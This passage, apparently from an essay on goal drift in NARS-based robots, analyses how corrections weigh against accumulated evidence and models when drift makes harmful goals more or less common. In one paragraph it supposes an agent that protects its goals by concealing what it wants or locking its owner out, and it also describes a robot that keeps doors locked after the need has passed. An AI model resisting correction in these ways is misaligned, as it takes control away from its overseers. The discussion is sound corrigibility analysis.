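A correction to a working robot is weighed against everything the robot has already derived. The charging example shows how much timing matters. Suppose the errands and the 0.7 threshold are unchanged, and the owner again tells the robot that charging is undesirable. Each repetition of this instruction is a new input that adds another nine units of contrary evidence.

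| Errands before the correction | Desirability before | After one instruction | Instructions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 3 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 |

After 200 errands, the robot's desire to charge is barely stronger than it was after 20, yet the owner has to repeat the instruction five times. The strength of the desire alone doesn't show how entrenched it has become. These figures support Wang's emphasis on a system's early years and also mean that the mistakes people discover last are the hardest to correct.

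The owner could speak with more authority. An instruction with a confidence of 0.99 counts as 99 units of evidence, enough to stop the robot from charging even after 500 errands. But if the instruction was a mistake, the robot would need evidence from more than 500 errands to overcome it. And if the robot gave that much weight to anything people told it, a stranger could redirect it as easily as the owner.

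The owner's correction needs enough weight, and it also has to address the beliefs behind the goal. If she only lowers the robot's desire to charge, the robot will still believe that charging helps with deliveries, and it can derive the goal again on the next errand. She would do better to teach it that a battery at 80% is enough for any trip in the building. She would also have to phrase a prohibition carefully, since Xu's example of the light and the button shows how a program can misread an instruction to avoid something.

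An agent that protected its final goals, as Bostrom expects, would be harder to correct in a different way, because it would have a reason to prevent the correction. If it were capable enough, it might conceal what it wanted or lock the owner out. In a NARS robot, usually only accumulated evidence supports the old goal, and the owner can outweigh that with more evidence. Unless the robot has derived the goal of keeping its goals, it has no reason to resist her. This is probably the best argument that drifting goals make a system easier to steer. But the owner's corrections are no more permanent than the goals they replaced, so later experience can undo them.

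### When the original goal was a mistake

Drift can also protect people from a designer's error. Suppose a designer tells a robot to deliver as many parcels as possible, and it starts racing through crowded corridors. It learns that collisions slow it down, so it derives the goal of giving way to people. If that goal becomes independent of the original one, the robot may go on giving way even when this means fewer deliveries. People in the corridor are then safer than they would be around a robot that pursued only its original goal.

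Nothing ensures that drift goes in this direction, however. Let $p$ be the chance that an original goal is harmful and $q$ the chance that a goal a system drifts to is harmful. If a share $s$ of the systems have drifted, the share with a harmful goal is

$$(1-s)\,p + s\,q.$$

Suppose half the robots have drifted and $q$ is 20%. If careless designers chose a harmful original goal half the time ($p$ = 50%), drift would lower the share of harmful robots from 50% to 35%. If careful designers did so 5% of the time, drift would raise the share from 5% to 12.5%. Drift therefore helps when $q$ is lower than $p$, and its effect gets worse as designers get better at choosing goals. Anyone who shares Muehlhauser's doubts about specifying what people want should expect $p$ to be high, and so has more reason to welcome some drift than someone who trusts the designers.

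The calculation treats $q$ as independent of the original goal, which makes drift look better than it is. An owner might tell a robot to keep everyone out of a corridor while the floor dries, and the robot might derive the goal of locking the doors. If the original goal then fades and the derived one doesn't, the doors stay locked after the floor is dry. A system can thus drift away from a bad goal but keep the harmful means it adopted to achieve that goal.

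A powerful system that never gave up a bad goal could do harm for as long as it ran, and drift might end that harm sooner. But the drift would have to happen before the system did something irreversible, and nobody could choose when it happened. An owner who recognised the mistake would do better to correct the goal deliberately than to wait for it to drift.

In these terms, Wang's education proposal is a plan for lowering $q$. If good teaching brought $q$ down to 2%, even the careful designers' robots would be safer after drifting than before. Nobody has yet reported an estimate of $q$ for any NARS system.
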